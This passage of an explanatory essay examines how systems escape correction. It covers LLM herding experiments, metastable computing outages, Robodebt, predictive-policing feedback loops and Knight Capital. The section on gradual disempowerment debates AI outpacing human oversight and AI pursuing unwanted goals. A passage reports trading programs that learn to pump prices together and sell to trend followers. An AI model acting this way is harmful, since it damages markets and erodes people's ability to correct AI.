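Kohli's agents never copy one another, but investors may also sell together because they see others selling, which economists call herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd by repeating an experiment that other economists had run on 32 finance professionals.

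In the experiment, an asset trades at 50 but is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or stay out. A trader herds if she buys after others have bought, whatever her signal. In one version, everybody knows there has been news about the asset, and traders always do best by following their own signals. In another, the price-setter cannot tell whether there has been news and so adjusts the price too slowly, which can make it profitable to copy earlier traders.

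Four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon took the professionals' place. They followed their own signal in 61 percent of decisions in the first version and 97 percent in the second, compared with 46 and 51 percent for the professionals. None of the models herded, but the results by model that Hansen and Lee (2026) presented in June 2026 differ widely for the first version. Llama 3 followed its signal 98 percent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so less often than the professionals, mostly because they acted on one signal but made no trade when they got the other.

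The models avoided herding partly by ignoring useful information. In one case the price was 62, and the earlier trades implied that the asset was worth 83 even to someone with a bad signal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet computed a value of 30 from its signal alone and chose to sell. When Hansen and Lee added instructions on how to make the most profitable decision, the models followed their own signal only 19 percent of the time and herded in 47 percent of decisions, nearly eight times as often as the professionals. A trading firm would presumably prefer this version because it is more profitable.

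The models also made similar mistakes that a herding test would miss. When good news was marked green and bad news red, they followed the signal 99 percent of the time. When the colors were swapped, they followed it only 51 percent of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they bought on bad news or sold on good. If many clients relied on such a model, they could make the same wrong trade at the same moment without watching one another.

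Hansen and Lee define herding as setting aside one's own information to follow the market, and they deliberately do not study what happens when many traders use one model. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Kohli's. Agents that apply the same risk rule to the same news would not be herding by this definition, because each would follow its own signal, but they would still sell together.

Other evidence suggests that the models' independence depends on the task. In a group experiment described in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reach agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested, whereas Llama 3 could do so only in groups of up to about 30. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when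 a market is under stress, as it is in a crash.

Trading programs that learn by trial and error can also end up acting together because it is profitable. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarizes joint work by Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji on programs that can anticipate how today's trade will change tomorrow's opportunities. The researchers put these programs into a simulated market with trend followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. When there was enough trend following, the programs learned, without communicating, to buy together on good news, push the price above the asset's value, and sell to the trend followers on the way down.

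Goldstein (2026) adds in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that simpler programs, which only react to past results, did not produce the same pattern. They did learn to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised their profits but left less trading in the market to absorb a shock.

The idea that well-informed traders can make a trend worse predates AI. *Conditional Estimates of Diffusion Processes for Evaluating the Positive Feedback Trading* (2021) recounts a 1990 argument by the economist Bradford De Long and colleagues that a speculator who expects trend followers to buy tomorrow has a reason to buy today. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically for learning programs. This strategy's advantage comes from looking ahead, not from reacting quickly, so a limit on trading speed would not obviously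 remove it. Reducing trend following would, since the programs would have nobody to sell to at the inflated price.

Goldstein considers such experiments credible evidence about real markets because the programs, unlike human volunteers, do not know whether they are in a laboratory. But the programs' behavior also depends on how many trend followers the market contains and how far other traders can bet against a bubble, and the researchers chose both.

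## Why do computing services stay down after the first fault is gone?

In the Flash Crash, the E-mini was almost back to its earlier price less than 25 minutes after the trading halt. Computing services often recover far more slowly, and some stay down for hours after engineers have repaired whatever broke first. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a *metastable failure*. A *trigger*, such as a surge of traffic or the loss of some machines, overloads the service. A *sustaining effect*, a reinforcing feedback loop inside the service, then keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone.

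### How repeated requests keep a server busy

Programs that call a server, known as clients, usually resend a request if no answer arrives within a set time, the *timeout*. These retries work well against a brief glitch, but *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of how they go wrong. A server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Another program on the same machine then takes up some of the processing power, and the server's capacity drops to 600. Unanswered requests pile up at 100 a second. If the timeout is two seconds, requests start to time out after about 12 seconds, when 1,200 are waiting. Each client then resends its request, which doubles the load to 1,400 a second. When the other program finishes, capacity returns to 1,000, which is still less than the new load. The server spends its time on requests whose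 senders have stopped waiting, so the clients keep resending.

Huang and colleagues derive a load below which a service always recovers once the trigger ends:

safe load = normal capacity ÷ the largest multiple by which the loop can raise the load

With one retry, each request arrives at most twice, so this server is safe below 500 requests a second. With four retries, it is safe only below 200. Operators run services above the safe load because idle machines cost money. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support a service receiving 3,000 if a cache, a fast store of recent answers, answers nine out of ten. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. Its answers then arrive too late to refill the cache, and the overload continues.

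Bronson and colleagues call the feedback loop the root cause of such an outage, although engineers tend to blame the trigger. Many triggers can start the same loop, so removing one leaves the service exposed to the others. Once the loop is running, removing the trigger does not restore the service. Calling the loop the root cause is partly a choice about what to fix, since the outage would not have happened without a trigger either. The Amazon engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and others had long known of similar problems.

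*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified model, that a system can get stuck this way only if it has a feedback loop, meaning that some quantity in it depends on its own earlier value. The loop alone is not enough, since an ordinary queue has one and empties normally. In one of the paper's examples, a server answers three requests per round, and requests start to time out when more than four are waiting. A burst of eight requests clears. After a burst of ten, the server answers three in each round, three retries replace them, and the queue never empties, even if no new request arrives.

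### What the incident reports show

For their 2022 survey, Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. They added one from inside Twitter, which made 22 at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. About 45 percent of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or undetected bugs, and about 35 percent were surges in load. In more than half the cases, engineers had to turn away work to restore the service. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days. Metastable failures also caused at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the preceding decade.

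The reports were often brief, and Huang and colleagues marked several cases as only plausible. They also looked for outages that outlasted their triggers, so the survey cannot show how often an overload clears without help.

In a case from Twitter's internal data, a heavy-traffic test lengthened a service's queue, which gave the software more memory to clean up. The cleanup slowed the work and lengthened the queue further. Operators cut the load to its pre-test level, but the service kept getting worse until they restarted it.

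Some repairs strengthened the feedback loop. In 2014, storage servers at Amazon's SimpleDB database shut themselves down after several failed attempts to reach an overloaded locking service. Engineers then decided to let the servers retry without limit. About a year later, storage servers for another Amazon database, DynamoDB, retried without backing off and caused a similar outage. After an outage at Spotify, engineers added detailed error logging to understand it better, and in the next outage the logging made every retry use more resources.

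Huang and colleagues also deliberately caused such failures in a database copied across three machines. Clients sent about 6,200 requests a second, waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then briefly reduced the main machine's processing power.

| Processing power removed | For how long | Client load | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 78 percent | 10 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
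| 80 percent | 10 seconds | Normal | Stayed down, with useful work cut by about 90 percent |
| 80 percent | 9 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
| 80 percent | 10 seconds | About 30 percent lower | Recovered |

One second made the difference between recovery and collapse, and nobody could have diagnosed the problem that quickly. Speed is therefore a good explanation of why a service tips over. If the database, clients and timeouts had all run at a tenth of the speed, a ten-second trigger would have had as little effect as a one-second trigger did at full speed. But spare capacity also prevented the collapse, even at full speed. Once the service had collapsed, speed mattered little, because the overload would have lasted until somebody reduced the load, however slowly the machines ran.

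### Findings since 2025

Newer work tries to predict which services are vulnerable. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) say in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that better understanding of these failures had not yet made this possible. They simulated a server that could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. Clients waited five seconds for a response and retried up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned to five. A server whose queue could hold 150 requests stayed stuck for the remaining half hour, although new requests alone used only half its capacity. A server whose queue could hold only 35 recovered. At ten requests a second, a full queue of 150 means a wait of 15 seconds, three times the timeout, while a full queue of 35 means a wait of 3.5 seconds. A long queue therefore provides slack, in Perrow's sense, only if the work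 in it can wait.

The same group's *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) works out how far operators must cut traffic to end a failure. It models a server that can handle ten requests a second and receives 9.5, with up to three retries for each. The server's queue was still full ten minutes after a surge ended, but cutting arrivals to eight a second brought a quick recovery. The formula above gives a safe load of only 2.5 for this server, so it is a cautious guide to what a service needs in practice.

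*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that overload is a symptom, and that each component destabilizes another by trying to stabilize itself. The client resends a request because it has no answer, and the server works through everything it receives. Each rule is reasonable alone, as the two pricing rules for the fly book were. The failure then depends on the order in which the server does its work. In the paper's model, a server that answered first-time requests before repeated ones escaped the retry storm without any slowdown. Making clients wait longer after each failed attempt (*backoff*) also prevented the storm, but made answers slower.

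Backoff does less when the capacity shortage lasts, because it only spreads the retries over a period in which most of them will fail anyway. In *RetryGuard*, Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025) raised traffic by 200 percent on two linked Amazon services. Lambda, which runs customers' code, expanded almost at once, but the DynamoDB database behind it needed nearly 20 minutes. In the meantime Lambda kept resending requests that the database could not accept, and its average response time rose by 2,000 percent at the peak. With retries switched off, no retry storm formed. These results are compatible with those of Farahbakhsh and colleagues, because the server in their model had enough capacity again once the shock ended. The Amazon test also shows that a difference in speed between services can matter. Lambda adapted faster than the database it depended on, and slowing both equally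 would not have removed that mismatch.

Ordinary code seems poorly prepared to keep retries from overloading a service. In *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, Mehan and Saluja (2026) found 113 retry settings in 23 popular Python projects, and only one varied its delays at random. Without random variation, clients that fail together also retry together. None of the projects coordinated retries between services. In a simulated chain of five services, with three failing at once, standard retries raised the load by only a third, but that cut the share of successful requests from 55.4 to 41.5 percent. Their formula had predicted a tenfold rise in load, which did not happen because full queues turned requests away, so its figure is best read as an upper limit.

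### The Amazon outage of October 2025

An AWS outage in Northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted about fourteen and a half hours, although engineers repaired the original fault in under three. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence of events in Pacific time.

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. An AWS program called the Planner regularly drew up a new list of these addresses. AWS ran three copies of another program, the Enactor, to put the lists into effect, so that updates could continue if one copy failed. Each Enactor checked once, before it started, that its list was newer than the one in use.

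That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly while another put a much newer list in place and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new list with its old one, which the other Enactor then deleted. At 11:48 p.m. DynamoDB's main address in the region pointed to no machines. The deletion also blocked every Enactor from making further changes, so people had to fix the problem manually. They found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

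Speed explains little about this first fault. If every part had run at a tenth of its speed, the same steps would have happened in the same order. The fault occurred because one copy had fallen behind another, and a second check at the moment of writing would probably have caught it. The copies existed to make the system more reliable, which fits Perrow's warning about safety devices.

The metastable failure came next, in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. A manager program holds a lease on every physical server and confirms it every few minutes. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. Existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, then went back into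 the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several measures before they began limiting new work and restarting the manager's machines at 4:14 a.m. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease.

The loop accounts for only about a quarter of the time between the repair and the end of the outage:

| 20 October | Length | Main obstacle to recovery |
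| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | 3 h 3 min | The loop of expiring leases |
| 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | 5 h 8 min | A backlog of network settings for new virtual machines |
| 10:36 a.m. to 1:50 p.m. | 3 h 14 min | Limits on requests, which engineers lifted gradually |
| 1:50 to 2:20 p.m. | 30 min | The last dependent services |

The backlog also disrupted the load balancers, which spread traffic among machines, because they put new machines into service before the network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks alternately failed and passed, so the load balancers kept removing machines and putting them back. This extra work overloaded the health checks, which caused the system to remove even more capacity, including healthy machines. Engineers ended the cycle at 9:36 a.m. by switching off automatic removal. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a similar swing in the number of active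 servers at a large gaming company and cite it as a metastable failure that does not look like overload.

The manager got stuck because it was too slow to finish a renewal before the time limit, not because it moved too fast for people to keep up. A faster manager might have recovered. The delay in repair does partly support the speed explanation, since leases expired gradually over more than two and a half hours and a repair within ten minutes would have left far fewer to renew.

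### Identical machines without a loop

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 also outlasted its cause, although no machine made another one fail. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent Windows computers running its Falcon security software a file meant to gather data on possible new methods of attack, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The Hacker News (2024) reported that the main defect was a mismatch in the number of inputs. One part of the software worked with 21, but another supplied 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

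In the Hawkes model, the branching ratio between computers was zero. They failed together because they ran the same software and received the same file. Computers running Linux or macOS do not use that file, and CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that they were not affected. This was an extreme case of similar reactions, and it counts as a runaway failure only because the distribution system kept delivering the file until people stopped it.

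Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file protected computers that came online later. Many of those already crashing could not stay up long enough to download the good version (Calian, *Security Bulletin CrowdStrike Windows Crashes Related to Falcon Sensor*, 2024), so people had to repair them by hand. It took until 29 July for the number of Windows machines online to return to about 99 percent of its usual level, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

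### What a staged release changes

In a *staged release*, a company sends an update to a small group of machines and continues only if they stay healthy. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists extra deployment layers and acceptance checks among the company's changes. Staging is slower than sending a file to everybody at once, so it could be seen as a remedy for speed.

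Hypothetical versions of the July release help separate the two effects. If CrowdStrike had held the file for a day and then sent it to everybody, the update would have been slower but just as harmful. If the file had gone out evenly over 13 hours, ten times as long as it was actually live, withdrawing it after 78 minutes would have limited the crashes to about 800,000, because most computers would not yet have received it. If the company had sent it to 1 percent of computers, then 10 percent, then the rest, with ten minutes between stages and an automatic stop if computers stopped responding, this update would have crashed about 80,000 computers, and a sound one would have reached the last group after 20 minutes.

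The staged version is the safest and is also quicker than the trickle, assuming that ten minutes is long enough for crashes to show. Most of its benefit comes from making each group's update depend on what happened to the previous group, which is a form of correcting feedback. This decoupling needs some waiting, but only because evidence takes time to arrive, which favors decoupling over slowness as the explanation. A security company also has good reason to keep the wait short, since computers without the update may be open to a new attack.

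A longer trial does not help if the early group never meets the conditions that expose the fault. Huang and colleagues describe an Azure outage in July 2021 that began with a faulty update released just before a holiday weekend. The update used too much processing power, but traffic was light, which is probably why the problem went unnoticed. When normal traffic returned after the weekend, it overwhelmed the service. The choice of early group matters too, since a trial on Linux machines, however long, would have found nothing wrong with the CrowdStrike file.

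## How do slow failures escape control?

Extra time helps only if somebody sees evidence of a fault, believes it and has the power to act. Some failures last for years because one of these conditions is never met. Speed does not easily explain these failures, since the people in charge had plenty of time.

### Threats that build in full view

Crisis researchers call such a threat a *creeping crisis*. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define it as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and in many places, gives early signs, receives varying amounts of attention and never gets an adequate response from the authorities. A creeping crisis has no clear beginning or end, unlike the Cuban missile crisis, which began suddenly and ended within two weeks. Americans had been dying of AIDS for years when the Reagan administration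 began to treat it as a health crisis, after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.

A slow failure can get worse while public attention to it fades. Each careless prescription of antibiotics makes bacteria a little more resistant, and a hospital that contains one outbreak has not dealt with the cause. Its success may even end the public concern that could have led to action on that cause.

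Boin and colleagues list several reasons why attention lags. The public, the press and politicians can follow only so many problems at once. The worst damage may come after the next election, and a politician who acts now invites questions about why nobody acted earlier. People may also value whatever creates the threat, such as cheap antibiotics or cars.

The definition includes only threats that authorities failed to address properly, so it cannot show how many slow threats people noticed and dealt with. Boin and colleagues offer it as an untested starting point for research and list many open questions.

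In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner called the long early stage of a disaster the incubation period. During this period, events that contradict an organization's beliefs about its hazards accumulate, and nobody notices them or understands what they mean.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in 1997 how an organization can move towards an accident without anybody choosing to. Managers look for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures push daily practice towards the limit of safe operation. That limit is hard to see from inside the organization, because a crew that has used up half its safety margin can still finish the day without an accident, just like a crew that has used none. Sidney Dekker developed this idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011), which describes a series of small steps that each look sensible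 to the people taking them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan documented a slow failure in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981. They investigated, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. Each safe return with damaged seals made the next damaged seal look normal, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had largely followed NASA's own rules.

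This was a reinforcing loop that built up over 24 successful flights in nearly five years. Engineers had weeks or months between launches to examine the seals. More time might not have helped, because they were drawing the wrong conclusion from evidence they already had.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government program that demanded repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The Department of Human Services began developing it in late 2014. Benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, which recipients report as they go. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the program, sets out how it worked:

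1. The program took a person's pay for a whole year from tax records and divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights.
2. It compared this average with the income that the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, it asked the person to show that the reported figure was right.
4. If the person could not do so, the department demanded money back.

Income averaging fails for anyone whose pay varies. Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then received benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reported no income. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over the whole year, at $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. To clear herself she needs evidence of when she was paid, perhaps from years earlier, since the program went back to the 2010–11 tax year. Students were especially exposed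 because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

Officials had used averaging before, but the later Royal Commission found they did so "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information, according to the Law Society Journal. Now the government planned to apply it to more than 850,000 cases and collect over $1 billion. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the program raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, put the figures at $1.76 billion and some 526,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.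 The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Warnings about Robodebt began before the program started. The National Anti-Corruption Commission is the source for most of the warnings in the table. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023), the member of parliament Andrew Wilkie recalls warning ministers in 2016, along with the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* covers the warning from Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, and Community Legal Centres Australia covers the tribunal decisions.

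| When | Warning | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | The Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the law | The proposal that Cabinet ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem |
| 2016 | Recipients, politicians and the press complained | In January 2017 Human Services paused the program to improve how it dealt with recipients, and kept averaging |
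| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman investigated | In April he judged the program consistent with the law, and it resumed |
| 2017 | Whiteford warned of the averaging error | The program continued |
| Various dates | Tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous individual cases | The program continued |
| 2018 | The head of Human Services raised doubts about its lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer | The program continued |
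| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law | In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone |

The problem with the Amazon fly book took weeks to notice and a minute to fix. One department had noticed the problem with Robodebt before the program started, but the government took five years to decide to stop it. Deception explains part of the delay. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that one official had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, and it did not refer the two officials for prosecution because too little of the evidence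 was admissible in a criminal court.

Even honest warnings often failed to reach anyone who could end the program. Many of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address this problem. It recommended that managers review what frontline staff tell them, and that budget proposals include any legal advice about whether they need a change in the law. It also recommended that departments finalize draft legal opinions within three months or record why they haven't, and that senior officials be told about tribunal cases that raise important legal questions. Unless those officials heard about such cases, a tribunal member could cancel one person's debt while the same rule kept producing others.

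The pause in early 2017 is as close as a real case comes to the slowing test. Officials had several months to examine the program while it was stopped. They worked on how recipients experienced it, then restarted it with the same flaw. The pause did not correct the flaw because the reviewers were not asking whether averaging was valid, and the Ombudsman, who was asking whether it was lawful, got misleading answers.

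Legal advice in both 2014 and 2019 concerned the conflict between averaging and social security law. The 2014 advice came from inside one department, and Cabinet never saw it. The 2019 advice came from the Solicitor-General, and the government abandoned the method within about two months. The program's pace had not changed. The comparison is imperfect because by 2019 the government also faced a Federal Court challenge and had received years of bad publicity, but it suggests that the outcome depended more on who received the advice and the authority behind it than on the program's speed.

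### Weak correction as a cause of its own

Robodebt also fits the structure explanation poorly. No demand for money triggered another, so there was no reinforcing feedback to make the failure grow. The program could tolerate delays, and staff could have gone back to older ways of checking income, so it was loosely coupled by most of Perrow's criteria. His chart also puts welfare agencies among the loosely coupled systems. Loose coupling gave people at Human Services a chance to correct the mistake, but nobody reversed it for more than four years.

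What Robodebt had from the critics' list was similar reactions, because one rule treated every recipient in the same wrong way. That made the failure large, and weak correction made it last. *Weak correction* here means that those who could stop a failure receive the signal late, distorted or not at all, or have too little power or motive to act on it. For a failure with no loop in it, the arithmetic is simple:

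total harm = harm per month × months until somebody stops it

Robodebt raised an average of about $33 million in debts a month. At a tenth of that pace, with the same end date, the total would have been about $173 million. Speed therefore amplified the harm, which matters for the people a slower program would have spared. But a slower program would also have produced fewer complaints and might have run longer.

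Automation made the scale possible, since officials working by hand could not have accused so many people, and this supports the speed explanation. But automation also changed how results were checked. The old practice usually involved the recipient's agreement and some other evidence that the average was reliable, while the new one left it to the recipient to disprove the result. Keeping the old checks would have slowed the program, but they were valuable because they caught errors.

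None of this would surprise systems engineers, who treat safety as a problem of control. But an account that lists only complexity, coupling, feedback and similar reactions leaves out correction. Its usual remedies, such as looser links or extra slack, would have done little here because they would not have put the legal advice in front of Cabinet.

Britain's Post Office made a comparable mistake with Horizon, accounting software that it installed in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually held the person running the branch responsible, and by 2015 it had prosecuted about 700 people. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court in London found that errors in Horizon could produce false shortfalls. Many of the accused said helpline staff had told them nobody else was having the problem. Treating each complaint as isolated made a software fault look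 like dishonesty by hundreds of people. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, so, as in Robodebt, the people with the least access to the system had to prove it wrong.

One slow case is enough to show that loss of control does not require speed. It is harder to show how much weak correction contributes, because inquiries investigate disasters and rarely study the faulty programs that someone quietly fixed in the first month. Nobody has counted those programs, so these cases cannot show how often a slow failure escapes correction.

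### A slow loop that supplies its own evidence

Police forces have used software to decide where to send patrols. Crime records come from residents' reports and from what officers find on patrol, and officers can find crime only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes what happens when such records are used to decide where patrols go next.

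The simplest model has one officer, two districts and an urn of red and black balls. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. A red ball sends the officer to district A and a black ball to district B. If the officer finds a crime, someone adds another ball of the same color to the urn, which makes another visit to that district more likely.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols sent to A eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and on luck, and not reliably at 50 percent. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If it starts with ten of each, the share usually ends up between about 30 and 70 percent.

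If the rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. When a visit to A finds a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent of the time, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B. The reason is that B gains balls a little faster for each visit and then gets more visits. Write x for the share of balls that belong to A, and λ for the chance that a visit finds a crime. New balls arrive in the ratio

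A : B = x·λ_A : (1 − x)·λ_B

whereas an accurate record of crime would need the ratio λ_A : λ_B.

Starting with ten balls of each color and ignoring chance, district B would need about 37 years of daily patrols to reach a 60 percent share. The shift is faster if the software discards old records, because each new record then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues tested this with figures for two districts in Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. The estimated rates of drug crime justified sending 56.7 percent of patrols to the first district, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending all of them there.

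They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that uses the same kind of aftershock model as the Hawkes process. Over a simulated year, its patrol shares varied widely from one run to the next and did not settle at the right level. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

The proposed correction changes which discoveries enter the record. If patrols go to A 90 percent of the time, the software ignores 90 percent of the crimes that officers discover there, and only 10 percent of those they discover in B. New balls then arrive in the ratio

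A : B = x(1 − x)·λ_A : (1 − x)x·λ_B = λ_A : λ_B

In the simulations, the correction kept patrols close to the right shares, though the results remained noisy. It assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime data are often skewed by area and type of crime, and that the correction might then fail. They did not test it on a working police force.

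This loop has the reinforcing feedback that Robodebt lacked, but it is slow and loosely coupled. A police chief could change the patrols any day but sees no reason to, because officers keep finding crime where the software sends them and the records seem to confirm the forecast. Waiting longer produces more of the same evidence. Halving the number of patrols would only double the time the model takes to reach the same result, while the correction works at any pace because it stops the effects of the software's own choices from being counted as facts about crime. Occasional patrols in randomly chosen districts would also give the chief evidence that does not depend on the forecast.

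### Losing influence gradually

In the police example, a system damages the evidence people need to correct it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could similarly damage the institutions people use to correct other failures.

One argument about slow failures starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, so firms have to hire people and please them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all withhold their cooperation. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes can pay less attention to their citizens.

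If AI takes over most work, companies and states come to depend less on people without anybody planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that does not. A state that taxes AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or consult them. Automated police would not refuse an unjust order. Each change might look like an improvement at the time because goods become cheaper or crime falls.

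The reinforcing loop lies in the links between institutions. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which then favor more automation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can influence the state that is usually expected to regulate them, as the tobacco industry did when it spent decades shaping both policy and attitudes to smoking.

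The loss of influence can begin in ordinary conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, treats relying on a chatbot as a concern only when it distorts a person's view of reality or leads them to value judgments that are not really their own. If teams of people and AI that work this way are more productive than people alone, they could come to do much of society's important work.

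The process is gradual, but speed contributes to it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labor to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely, and they think AI development may move faster than regulators can respond. Their argument is a forecast, so it is not evidence that slow loss of control has happened.

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose jobs or rights tend to resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance, but think that AI surveillance and policing could make protest much less effective.

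The main objection, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, is that a gradual loss of influence would let people study the problem as it developed and use capable AI to help solve it, whereas a sudden seizure of power by AI might leave no time to respond. The essay adds that even without wages, people would own capital and could tax AI income. It concludes that the convincing versions of the scenario depend either on AI systems pursuing goals people do not want or on a small group gaining most of the power. A reply, *Also very rough response*, disputes this for AI that is "aligned" in the common sense of doing roughly what its developer wants.

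Robodebt weakens the part of the objection that relies on time. The flaw was simple and the warnings were public, but the government still took more than four years to stop. Under pressure from courts, journalists, legal aid lawyers and opposition politicians, it did stop and promised to repay the money. After a change of government in 2022, a Royal Commission investigated the officials responsible. These institutions had influence because governments need votes and public cooperation. If AI reduced that need before people recognized the danger, more time would help them less, because they would be losing the means to force a correction.

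## What is the strongest case that speed is a cause in its own right?

There are four good arguments that speed may be a cause where it is present, although people can also lose control of slow systems such as Robodebt, which ran for years. A fast machine does more damage before anybody stops it, and competition for speed can use up slack. Machines that outpace people may also behave in ways that slower systems do not, and investors who can get out quickly may have more reason to run.

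### A faulty program and a 45-minute delay

Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. On 1 August that year it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because a program kept repeating orders it had already completed. The SEC's order settling its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the error back nine years.

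The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained a function, Power Peg, that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had completed a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS without checking whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched the old function on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

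On 1 August the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

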